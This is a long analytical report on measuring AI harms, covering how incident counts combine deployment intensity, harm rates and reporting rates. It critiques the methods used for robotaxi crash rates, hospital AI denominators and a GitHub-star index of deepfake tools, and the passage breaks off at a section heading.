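# Deployment intensity and accumulated risk in monitoring AI harms

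## Why a count of AI incidents does not measure risk

AI incident monitoring is the practice of recording events in which an AI system harmed someone, or nearly did, and looking for patterns in the record. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long done the same with their own accidents, and became safer partly because of it. The record for AI is young, mostly voluntary, and built largely from news reports. The simplest figure to draw from it is the yearly total, which is rising. The AI Incident Database, one of the two main public collections, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Until 2022 the annual number had stayed under 100.

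The count of AI incidents rose 55 per cent in 2025. AI may have become more dangerous, but people also used AI systems a good deal more than in 2024, and reporters may have been readier to write about what went wrong. Any of these would raise the count, and a regulator would want to respond differently to each. For example, a product that has become more dangerous needs fixing, while a rise that comes from better reporting of an old problem shows only that reporting has improved.

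### Three factors in one number

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list three things that a raw count runs together: the scale on which people use the systems, the frequency of harm per use, and the propensity of anyone to observe and report the harm. The three multiply:

reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share reported

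Exposure is the number of opportunities for a given harm to occur during the period, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure. The share reported is the fraction of harmful events that end up in the record. The equation holds by definition, but it is useful because it shows that the incident count, the only known number in it, depends on three unknown ones.

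A hypothetical AI system is used 10 million times a year, and one use in 10,000 harms somebody. Observers report 5 per cent of the 1,000 harmful events, or 50 incidents. The next year they report 100. The increase could come from twice as many uses, twice the rate of harm per use, or twice the share of harmful events reported, so the count alone does not show whether the system has become riskier to use.

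| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Harmful events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Year 2, if use doubles | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Year 2, if the harm rate doubles | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Year 2, if reporting doubles | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

The number of AI incident reports can double because use has doubled. Twice as many people are then harmed, but the risk from each use is the same as before. Reports can also double because people report a larger share of incidents, even if the amount of harm hasn't changed. Several changes probably happen together more often than one happens alone. For example, if use triples while the rate of harm per use falls by a third, reports still double, even though each use has become safer.

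If the share of harms that gets reported holds steady, reports and total harm grow at the same rate, even when nobody knows whether that share is 5 per cent or 50. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel if an analyst compares two periods with a fixed method. However, the trend in total harm does not separate changes in use from changes in the harm rate. The way the databases collect their entries also gives reasons to doubt that the share reported is steady.

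Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the missing exposure figure a missing denominator, since a rate divides the number of harms by the number of opportunities for them. Santoro came to the problem while advising a project of the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and the charity Arcadia Impact. Mengesha and colleagues come from the same circle, so the two sources are not independent. He separates better detection from better reporting, and so has four explanations for a doubling of the incident count instead of three. Autonomous vehicles are his one exception, because regulators can observe both crashes and miles and compare crashes per million miles across companies. In hiring, the unit to count is clear enough, the individual decisions that AI shapes, but nobody knows how many there are. In healthcare, the unit itself is unsettled, and for deepfakes there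 is neither an agreed unit nor a registry of generative AI use.

An incident count can serve as a lower bound on harm even without a denominator, so Santoro's description of a numerator alone as "uninterpretable" seems a little too strong. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded incidents as such a bound, reasoning that true harm cannot be less than what is on record. The bound is somewhat uncertain, since the AI Incident Database also includes alleged harms and near misses. But the count does show that some harm of a given kind is occurring, and roughly what it looks like.

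### How a harm gets into a database

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is modelled on aviation accident reporting. Its working definition of an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Members of the public submit reports, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the material comes mainly from news and trade media. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom appear to submit an incident when they happen to read about one.

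The other large collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, compiles with an automated pipeline. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, in which harm occurred; hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm; and unrelated news. The pipeline keeps between 10 and 30 of about 1,000 AI events a day (the methodology page gives both figures). The OECD acknowledges that these are likely only a subset of all incidents and hazards.

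When Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the monitor, the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Both were tracking the same world, so the difference comes from how each collects reports and what each includes. The monitor's criteria are broad enough that one of its hazards is a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

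Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to exist and survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. If each filter let through half of what reached it, one harm in 64 would enter the database. If one filter then let everything through, the count would double with no change in the harm.

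The filters also favour some harms over others. Mengesha and colleagues consider acute, dramatic and novel harms with articulate English-speaking victims the most likely to pass, such as a fatal collision or a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads online. Their example of a harm least likely to pass is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises residents of certain postcodes until somebody replaces it, without anyone having named the pattern. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, noted that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or more sensational. If editors lose interest in a harm as it becomes familiar, the share reported falls as the harm becomes common, and the count could level off while the harm keeps growing.

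The share of incidents reported has changed for reasons internal to the databases. Intake at the AI Incident Database dropped in 2022. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student analysis on the database's blog, attributes the drop to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents. The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been re-annotating older entries with the new one, so for a while a comparison across that date mixed two methods. Entries also arrive late. Among the newest on the AI Incident Database home page in September 2026 were the case of a Kansas police lieutenant, arrested in 2022, who had tracked his estranged wife with a number-plate reader, and an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT, which emerged at trial. Stanford HAI warns that totals for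 past years keep changing for this reason. Late entries presumably affect the most recent year most, so the count of 362 for 2025 will probably grow.

The numbers that the database assigns to incidents as it adds them do not give a cleaner series either. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, and Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 counts 148. These counts measure how fast editors added entries, which depends on how many editors and submitters there were as well as on what happened in the world.

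The identity above holds only if each report stands for one harmful event. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the database, explain why this is often not the case. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. It is unclear when the harm began and ended, and whether to count it as one incident or one for every family. A chatbot with millions of users can repeat the same failure thousands of times under a single entry.

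Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The researchers estimated that the harms behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because two of the 2025 entries were composite stories about large numbers of users. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Some of the duplicates arise because the monitor attaches new articles to an event only within a four-day window, so a lawsuit or feature that appears months later is likely to enter as a separate event. Depending on what one counts, the increase from 2024 to 2025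 was therefore threefold, sixfold, about tenfold or several thousandfold.

Stanford HAI notes that the two databases, despite their differences, both show a sharp increase in incidents. Their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because they probably draw on many of the same articles. The OECD has tried to correct for press attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. The OECD (2026) reported in a conference presentation that this ratio had stayed stable while the absolute number of incidents rose, and the monitor's home page makes the stronger claim that incidents are falling as a share of AI news. This suggests that much of the increase comes from growth in AI coverage generally. The ratio is not a harm rate, however, because the volume of news is a poor measure of exposure to AI. For example, a story about a chip maker's share price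 adds to the denominator even though it doesn't reflect any use of AI.

Survey data, which do not depend on newspaper coverage, are more mixed. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. These figures are self-reported and do not include how much more AI the organisations were using in 2025, so they do not establish the harm rate either.

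### Use, and what use leaves behind

If reporters caught every harm and companies published every mile driven and every conversation, it would be possible to calculate a reliable harm rate. That rate would still cover only what happened while people were using the systems, not what remains after they stop.

Accountants and demographers separate flows from stocks. A flow is a quantity counted over a period, like births in a year, and a stock is what exists at a moment, like the population on 1 January. Deployment intensity, meaning how much people use an AI system per unit of time, is a flow. Accumulated risk, the potential for future harm that past deployment has left behind in installed systems, stored copies and unrepaired defects, is a stock. The framework of Mengesha and colleagues compares flows: harm in one period against exposure in the same period. AI monitoring has no settled standard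 yet for measuring the stock alongside them, but the bookkeeping is simple:

S(t) = k S(t−1) + a(t)

S(t) is the stock at the end of period t, a(t) is what people add during that period, and k, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the old stock that survives it. If there are 1,000 installed systems, 90 per cent survive each year (k = 0.9), and people add 200 a year, the stock grows to 1,100, then 1,190, then 1,271, and approaches 2,000, the level at which the yearly loss of a tenth equals the 200 added. If additions stop, the stock shrinks by a tenth a year and takes between six and seven years to halve. If k = 1, nothing leaves the stock, and S(t) is a running total.

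A single constant k is a simplification, since a recall can remove most of a stock in a month after years in which hardly anything left it. S also counts only objects. Estimating risk requires some idea of how much harm each object could do, because a thousand obsolete systems in a cupboard pose less risk than a thousand in traffic.

Four quantities are easy to mistake for one another here: use per period; cumulative exposure, which is all use added up since some starting date; the installed base, which is the systems in service or ready for use at a moment; and unrepaired damage, which is whatever harm or defect nobody has yet put right. A robotaxi fleet shows them side by side. The company Waymo announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and over 200 million in February 2026, according to posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite, which works out at a little over 3 million miles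 a week in between. For the rest, imagine a fleet with 200 million miles behind it and 3,000 vehicles that each drive 1,000 miles a week, 600 of them with an unfixed braking fault. One week later:

| What happens during the week | Miles that week | Total miles | Vehicles ready for use | Vehicles with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 3 million | 203 million | 3,000 | 600 |
| Every vehicle drives twice as far | 6 million | 206 million | 3,000 | 600 |
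| The operator parks the fleet but keeps it ready | 0 | 200 million | 3,000 | 600 |
| Mechanics fix 500 vehicles overnight | 3 million | 203 million | 3,000 | 100 |
| The operator scraps 1,000 sound vehicles at the start | 2 million | 202 million | 2,000 | 600 |

Total miles never fall, so a large total is weak evidence of how dangerous the roads are today. If the fleet drives twice as far, the number of faulty vehicles stays at 600, but they cover 1.2 million miles a week instead of 600,000, so the fault would probably cause about twice as many crashes. Harm depends on both the number of faulty vehicles and how far they drive, and either can change without the other. If the operator parks the fleet, the crashes stop, and a monitor that counted only incidents would record a complete success even though all 600 vehicles would still be faulty when service resumed.

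When a developer retires an AI model and shuts down its service, use through that service falls to zero, but the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may remain on a disk from which someone can start it again. If the developer had released the weights for download, copies may also remain on machines the developer doesn't know about. Stored copies add nothing to an incident count until someone runs one and harm follows.

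Some harm continues after people stop using a system. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added an entry about an Australian patient whose doctor used an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. The scribe reportedly added a false claim to her record that she took psychedelic mushrooms. Even if a clinic stopped using such a scribe, the false claim would stay in the record until somebody corrected it.

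## Measuring how much AI systems are used

Measuring deployment intensity requires choosing what to count. The choice depends on the harm as well as the system, because exposure means opportunities for a particular harm. For a robotaxi, miles are a sensible measure of exposure to collisions, but a poor one for the risk that the operator leaks records of where passengers went, since that risk grows with the number of trips rather than their length.

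Six indicators are the obvious candidates:

| Indicator | What it counts | Who holds the figure | A harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | Distance that software drives | Vehicle operators, and regulators in part | Collisions |
| Weekly active users | People who use a service at least once in a week | The company behind the app | Emotional dependence on a chatbot |
| Conversations | Separate exchanges with a chatbot | The company behind the app | Dangerous medical advice |
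| Tokens | Text that a model reads and writes | The company that runs the model | Energy use |
| Automated decisions | Cases that software decides or ranks | Employers, banks and their suppliers | Discrimination |
| Agent actions | Steps such as sending an email or running a command | Whoever keeps the agent's logs | Deleted files, unwanted purchases |

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or a piece of a long one. Companies that run AI models bill by the token, so they know their totals well. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests inferring AI's environmental impact from how much people run the models, which tokens measure well. Tokens are less useful for measuring the risk from dangerous advice, since one short answer can be enough to hurt someone. Agents, which are AI systems that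 carry out a task in steps by themselves, need a separate count because one instruction may set off a hundred actions, any of which could go wrong, and a count of conversations would include that instruction only once.

Most of these figures exist, but companies hold them privately. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes hosts, the cloud companies and developers that run the models, from application providers, which build the products that people see. A host knows how much each customer uses a model, and an application provider knows more about what people use it for. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. An open-weight model running on somebody's own computer has no host, so any total from companies will miss that use. This gap matters most for misuse, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports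 that powerful open-weight models play a part in many misuse incidents.

Self-driving cars, whose use is measured in miles, have the best public usage figures. Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the state's tests, reports that cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles there in the year to November 2025 (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026). Chatbots and agents have no comparable public record. In 2024, Stein and Dunlop found that outsiders could learn who was using AI models only from broad surveys and traces of online activity.

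Revenue is a rough substitute for token counts because the average price per token changes. Bengio and colleagues put the growth in revenue from the most advanced models at over 400 per cent in a year, or more than fivefold. If the average price halved in that time, people bought more than ten times as many tokens. If it doubled because customers moved to more expensive models, they may have bought only about two and a half times as many.

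### How many people, and how much each of them does

Somebody who asks a chatbot one question on a Tuesday counts as a weekly active user, and so does somebody who works with it all day, every day. The number therefore shows how widespread use is, but not how intense. Imagine a coding assistant with a million weekly users in each of two years:

| Per week | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
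| Active users | 1 million | 1 million | None |
| Conversations | 5 million | 10 million | 2 times |
| Tokens | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 times |
| Agent actions | 5 million | 300 million | 60 times |

In the second year, each user holds twice as many conversations, each conversation is ten times as long, and the assistant takes 30 actions in each instead of one. If it deletes the wrong file once in every million actions in both years, the number of wrongly deleted files rises from 5 a week to 300. Harm per user is 60 times higher, although the error rate per action hasn't changed. Someone monitoring these harms with only the user count would probably conclude that the product had become dangerous.

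The share of firms that use AI has the same weakness, and it also cannot exceed 100%. Stein and Dunlop report that every company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue, was using systems such as GPT-4 or Claude by March 2024. The share for this group cannot rise further, even if those companies use AI much more.

In hiring, a count of adopters reveals little about how much AI is used. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report which estimates that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, and that more than 90 per cent of employers with such a system rely on it for initial screening. A company that screens 100 applicants a year and one that screens a million each count as one adopter. Employers do not have to disclose when they use AI in screening, software suppliers do not report volumes, and no regulator tracks the decisions, so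 nobody can say whether the growing number of discrimination cases reflects worse software or more screening. Even an analyst with full access would have to define what counts as a decision shaped by AI. If software ranks an applicant 400th and the recruiter reads only the first 50 applications, the software has in effect rejected that person, though the logs may not record a rejection.

Adoption doesn't always mean use, even among companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles. In the year to November 2024, 20 permit holders did no testing on California's public roads, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*.

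### One set of harms, three rates

Hospitals track adverse events and document clinical decisions, but for Santoro, calculating a harm rate for AI is difficult because there are three reasonable denominators. The first is the number of model outputs, which includes every risk score, prediction or warning flag the software produces, whether or not anyone looks at it. The second is the number of AI-assisted decisions, in which the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third is the number of patient encounters, meaning visits or stays during which an AI system was active.

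Suppose that AI played a part in 20 injuries at one hospital in a year:

| Denominator | Number in the year | Injuries per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2 million | 1 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 40 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 200 |

All three rates are correct, but a supplier of medical software would presumably prefer to quote the first. That rate is also the easiest to improve without helping any patients. If the hospital sets its software to update every score four times as often, outputs rise to 8 million and the rate falls by three quarters. Similarly, the rate per encounter halves if the hospital switches on a trivial AI feature for another 10,000 patients.

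The AI-assisted decision seems the most useful of the three, because it counts the moments when AI affects care. Most electronic health records do not flag such decisions today, but Santoro thinks better logging could fix this, whereas current hospital systems cannot trace an injury to one output among hundreds. But this denominator fits some harms badly. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound, there is no recommendation or response, so the software's worst failure does not count as a decision. Encounters would be a better denominator for missed alarms.

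To show that AI caused the injuries, researchers would need more than a denominator. As Santoro points out, they would have to compare AI-assisted care with care that didn't involve AI. He also wants hospitals to break the rates down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide large differences. In the example, 8 of the injuries might occur in 8,000 encounters with insured patients and the other 12 in 2,000 encounters with uninsured patients. The overall rate of 2 per 1,000 encounters would then combine rates of 1 per 1,000 for insured patients and 6 per 1,000 for uninsured patients.

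### Checking news reports against California's records

Autonomous vehicles are one of the few areas where researchers can compare incident reports from the news with an official record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 75 vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, covered by 565 media reports, from the AI Incident Database. It compared these with records from California, where companies testing autonomous vehicles must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage once a year.

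The two records are only weakly correlated. The database has 0 to 4 incidents a month and the state has up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts is 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. Late news coverage does not explain the difference. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series against the other by up to six months, the highest correlation was 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The small number of incidents probably explains some of the weak correlation, because chance would obscure any relationship even if the database were a fair sample of collisions.

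Abraham and colleagues calculated the trend per mile by dividing the database's incidents by California's mileage, which they had for December 2020 to November 2024. They counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat over those four years, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They take this as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, drives the incident count.

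However, the decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had never changed, chance would still produce a trend at least this steep, up or down, about 27 times in 100. The estimated fall of 0.023 a month adds up to 1.1 over four years, which is not small. But the average month had about half a million miles and less than one incident. A single incident in such a month gives a rate of 2 per million, and none gives zero, so the monthly rates vary too much to establish a trend. It is also doubtful that deployment, measured by test miles, was still growing by the end. Test miles fell from over nine million to 4,498,066 in the last of the four years, according to the Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders*. A company that moves its cars from testing to commercial service reduces the state's test total even if it drives more overall.

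The appendix to the same work gives a much stronger result. Its section on deepfakes reports the vehicle trend as a rate ratio of 0.357 (p < 0.001), a steep decline. But its section on vehicles reports a ratio of 1.436 (p = 0.007), a 44 per cent increase in monthly incidents about every 37 months, with no adjustment for mileage. The vehicle section also mentions a declining trend that appeared when the researchers dated incidents by when they were reported instead of when they happened. The 0.357 is probably left over from that earlier method. The variance of the incident data is also inconsistent, at 12 or more times the mean in one passage and 1.2 times in another, which supports this explanation. Neither ratio is evidence that the vehicles became safer per mile.

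Under state rules, California's collision and mileage figures both cover testing only. Section 227.48 of title 13 of the California Code of Regulations requires collision reports for vehicles under testing permits, and the California DMV does not require mileage reports for commercial operation. If companies also file collision reports for commercial trips, the collision figures will include driving that the mileage figures leave out.

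The incidents that Abraham and colleagues divided by those miles did not all come from test driving in California. News reports cover commercial robotaxis as well as test cars, and the researchers acknowledge that the incidents come from several jurisdictions while the miles are all from California. The 75 incidents also include allegations from 2021 that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which are unrelated to test miles and do not describe a crash. Dividing the state's own collisions by its own miles would have given a more consistent rate.

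*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) used those two records for 2015 to 2019. Crashes rose every year, and 2019 accounted for 43 per cent of both the crashes and the test miles. The rise in 2019 was therefore about as large as the extra driving would have produced at an unchanged crash rate.

The comparison has a second fault. Abraham and colleagues describe January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, but it is 74. Their appendix places October 2023 at position 57 in the collision series, which is right if January 2019 is position 0. On that numbering, 85 months would end in January 2026. The incident series does end in February 2025, so the collision data may continue for 11 months after that. If the analysis treated those months as having no incidents, the correlation of 0.123 is somewhat too high or too low, and it is hard to guess which. A correction would probably not change the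 general finding that news reports are a poor guide to monthly collisions.

### Crash rates for robotaxis

In the most recent national estimate, Mengesha and colleagues calculate that autonomous vehicles in the United States had about 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Mileage rose from about 57 million to about 187 million, so the number of incidents nearly doubled even though the rate fell by about two fifths.

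The mileage used to calculate this rate is partly a guess. The researchers started from Waymo's total of about 170 million miles and scaled it up to the whole industry, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share, 49 and 68 per cent. The 2025 rate would be about 7 per million miles using only the 68 per cent estimate, and about 4 using only the 49 per cent estimate. The 68 per cent figure is Waymo's share of crash reports, which is a questionable basis for estimating miles. The rate fell under either estimate, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

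It is tempting to compare these figures with human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year by 3.2 trillion miles and gets 2.1 per million. But the rates count different events:

| Vehicles and period | Events | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| California test cars, 2015–2019 | Crashes in automatic mode that companies reported to the state | About 27 |
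| US autonomous vehicles, 2025 | Incidents with injury or property damage | 5.4 |
| US human drivers | Crashes that police recorded | 2.1 |
| AI Incident Database incidents over California test miles, 2020–2024 | Mostly events in the news | 1.67 |

This table shows neither that autonomous vehicles crash 13 times as often as people nor that they are slightly safer, because companies must report minor damage that human drivers often would not report to the police, while newspapers do not cover most collisions.

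A fair comparison of crash rates needs the same kind of crash on similar roads. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises such a comparison by Kusano and colleagues (2024), who compared 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles with human benchmarks. Waymo's rate was 80 per cent lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55 per cent lower for police-reported crashes. In a 2025 extension to 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

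Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo vehicles had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 per cent, in a more demanding comparison with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

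Waymo (2025) warns in the release notes for its safety data that California's police reports systematically leave out crashes that damage only property. Unless researchers corrected for this, a human benchmark built from those reports would be too low and would make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo also left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison with human drivers because it had driven too few miles there.

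*Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out a more basic limitation of such studies, which is that they need mileage from the operator and so cover only operators that publish it. Good results for Waymo are not evidence about its competitors. The paper instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a robotaxi's crashes than of a human driver's, the robotaxi compares better with human drivers at intersections than elsewhere. But the mix would be the same if the robotaxi had twice as many crashes of every type, so this method cannot show whether it is safer overall.

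Fatal crashes are too rare to compare autonomous and human drivers confidently so far. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a human rate of 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have about two or three in 200 million miles. Autonomous vehicles could drive that far without a fatal crash by luck.

A crash rate over all miles since a company started is also slow to show a change. If a fleet had one crash per million miles for its first 150 million miles and two per million for the next 50 million, its current rate would have doubled, but its published average would have risen by only 25%, to 1.25 per million. For monitoring, crashes and miles from the latest quarter are more useful than a longer record.

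### What governments could ask companies to report

Stein and colleagues propose that governments request usage data from AI companies, as regulators do in other industries. Hosts could report their number of users and the total volume of use, with breakdowns by industry and region. Application providers could report what people use their products for, such as screening CVs or providing therapy, and how much the AI uses tools such as a web browser. The proposed data also include refused requests and closed accounts, as measures of misuse, and chat logs from users who consent.

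The breakdown by purpose is the most valuable item for calculating harm rates. Calculating the rate of harmful medical advice, for example, requires the number of medical conversations, and a company's total volume is only a very loose upper limit on that number. Governments could ask for such counts without seeing anyone's chats, although the company would have to sort the conversations by topic, probably with software. Stein and colleagues note that figures by industry could also reveal business opportunities to competitors, and that a company that has to report misuse has a reason to look for it less carefully.

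Companies could supply the data voluntarily, but the most cooperative ones would probably supply the most, which would skew the totals. Stein and Dunlop found in 2024 that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information with public bodies, and that governments lacked the power to demand usage data. Stein and colleagues cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 as a model for compulsory reporting, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to submit specific data.

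Progress since then has been uneven. The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of systems after release and reporting of serious incidents. Santoro expected the incident rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In American healthcare, the federal rules Santoro reviewed require organisations to describe training data and how they manage bias. In April 2026, he found no major regulator with a method for turning counts of adverse events into rates.

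California has gone further for vehicles. Researchers who wanted commercial mileage there used to have to get it from a different agency, the state's utilities commission. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined the commission's quarterly mileage with federal crash reports, because the commission did not receive crash reports from one of its two driverless programmes. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have required collision reports from commercial service as well as from testing.

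In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department's proposal had covered miles in both testing and commercial service. The requirements differ by type of permit, as Inside Global Tech notes, and some take effect later than others. Once the state receives both mileage and collision data from commercial service, it will be able to calculate crash rates for every operator, including those that don't publish their mileage.

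## Measuring installed systems and stored model copies

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's mileage reports for autonomous vehicles. A deepfake is a fake picture, video or recording of a real person made with AI. Much of the software is free and runs on people's own computers, where no company sees how they use it. Outsiders can see how popular the software is, so Abraham and colleagues used its popularity to build an index of the tools in circulation. They used this index in place of a figure for use, as they had done with miles for autonomous vehicles.

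The number of tools in circulation measures how many copies exist at one time, unlike miles travelled, which measure use over a period. It can stand in for use only if people use each copy about as much from one year to the next. If owners of deepfake software make twice as many fakes with the copies they already have, the index doesn't change, and the extra harm looks like greater danger per tool. Abraham and colleagues accept part of this point. They say their deepfake results show how reporting changes relative to the availability of tools, which is a weaker claim than one about risk per use.

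### How the deepfake index works

The index uses stars from GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Each project has a page called a repository, which any registered user can bookmark by giving it a star. Abraham and colleagues counted the stars on eight repositories, six for swapping faces and two for cloning voices. Because old tools become obsolete, they halve each star's weight every 24 months. They call the result a "depreciated installed base".

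This is the stock equation from the first section, S(t) = k S(t−1) + a(t), where the additions a(t) are new stars. The share surviving each month, k, is 0.5 to the power 1/h for a half-life of h months. A 24-month half-life gives k = 0.9715, so the stock loses just under 3 per cent of its weight each month.

If people add the same number a every month, the stock settles at a/(1 − k), where losses equal additions. With 1,000 additions a month:

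| Half-life | Share surviving each month | Level at which the stock settles | Rise six months after additions double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89.1% | 9,170 | 50% |
| 12 months | 94.4% | 17,800 | 29% |
| 24 months | 97.2% | 35,100 | 16% |

The same stars therefore produce a stock nearly four times as large with a 24-month half-life as with a six-month one. This difference is harmless if an analyst only compares months, because the constant factor cancels out. The last column matters more because an index with a long half-life reacts slowly. When a new tool suddenly becomes popular, incidents can rise well before the index does, making the rate of incidents per tool appear to jump.

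Abraham and colleagues then rescale the stock to run from 10 to 100 so that it is easier to interpret. Rescaling of this kind normally stretches the figures so that the lowest month becomes 10 and the highest becomes 100, which does not preserve ratios. If the real stock grew a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, the index would grow only tenfold. A doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 would raise the index by 17 per cent, from 10.9 to 12.7, while a doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 would raise it by 83 per cent. This is a flaw because the purpose of a denominator is to show by what factor exposure has grown. Dividing every month's figure by the same number would have preserved the ratios and made the index just as readable.

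The choice of repositories probably distorts the early years as well. The eight were the leading ones in December 2025, so the index omits any tool that was popular in 2019 but has since disappeared, and it likely understates how much software was around at the start. It also leaves out commercial apps and websites, which anyone can use without visiting GitHub.

### The regression

Abraham and colleagues then ask how many incidents they would expect each month, given the index and the amount of public attention to deepfakes. They use a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that scatter more widely than pure chance would make them:

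log(μₜ) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃Mₜ + log(Eₜ)

Here μₜ is the expected number of incidents in month t, Eₜ is the index of tools, and Mₜ is media attention, measured by how often people search Google for "deepfake". The terms in t and t² allow for a curved trend in incidents over time, and the regression estimates the four β coefficients.

The index has no coefficient of its own, so using it means assuming that twice as many tools produce twice as many incidents, all else equal. That is reasonable for miles driven, since each extra mile adds another chance of a crash. It is much less obviously reasonable for deepfake software, since one fraudster with one copy can make hundreds of fakes.

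The estimates are imprecise. A rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on Google's scale of 0 to 100, is associated with 88 per cent more incidents, but the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.121). The upward curve in the trend is close to significant (p = 0.055). People search for deepfakes partly because they have heard about more of them, so the media term, which adjusts for searches, may remove some of the real growth in harm along with the hype.

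From the regression, Abraham and colleagues calculate what they call excess risk, the gap between observed and expected incidents per unit of the index:

excess risk = log(yₜ/Eₜ) − log(μₜ/Eₜ)

where yₜ is the number of incidents in the database after a correction for late reports. The index appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves log(yₜ/μₜ). So the measure is observed incidents divided by expected incidents, on a log scale. It is zero whenever the month turns out as the regression predicts, however many incidents that is. The index still has some influence through μₜ, but so do the time trend and the searches.

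The formula is also undefined for a month with no incidents, because zero has no logarithm. In the first years of the data, at least three in four months had none. The analysis must have replaced those zeros with some other value, such as a small constant, and the choice of value affects how low those early months score.

### A break in March 2022

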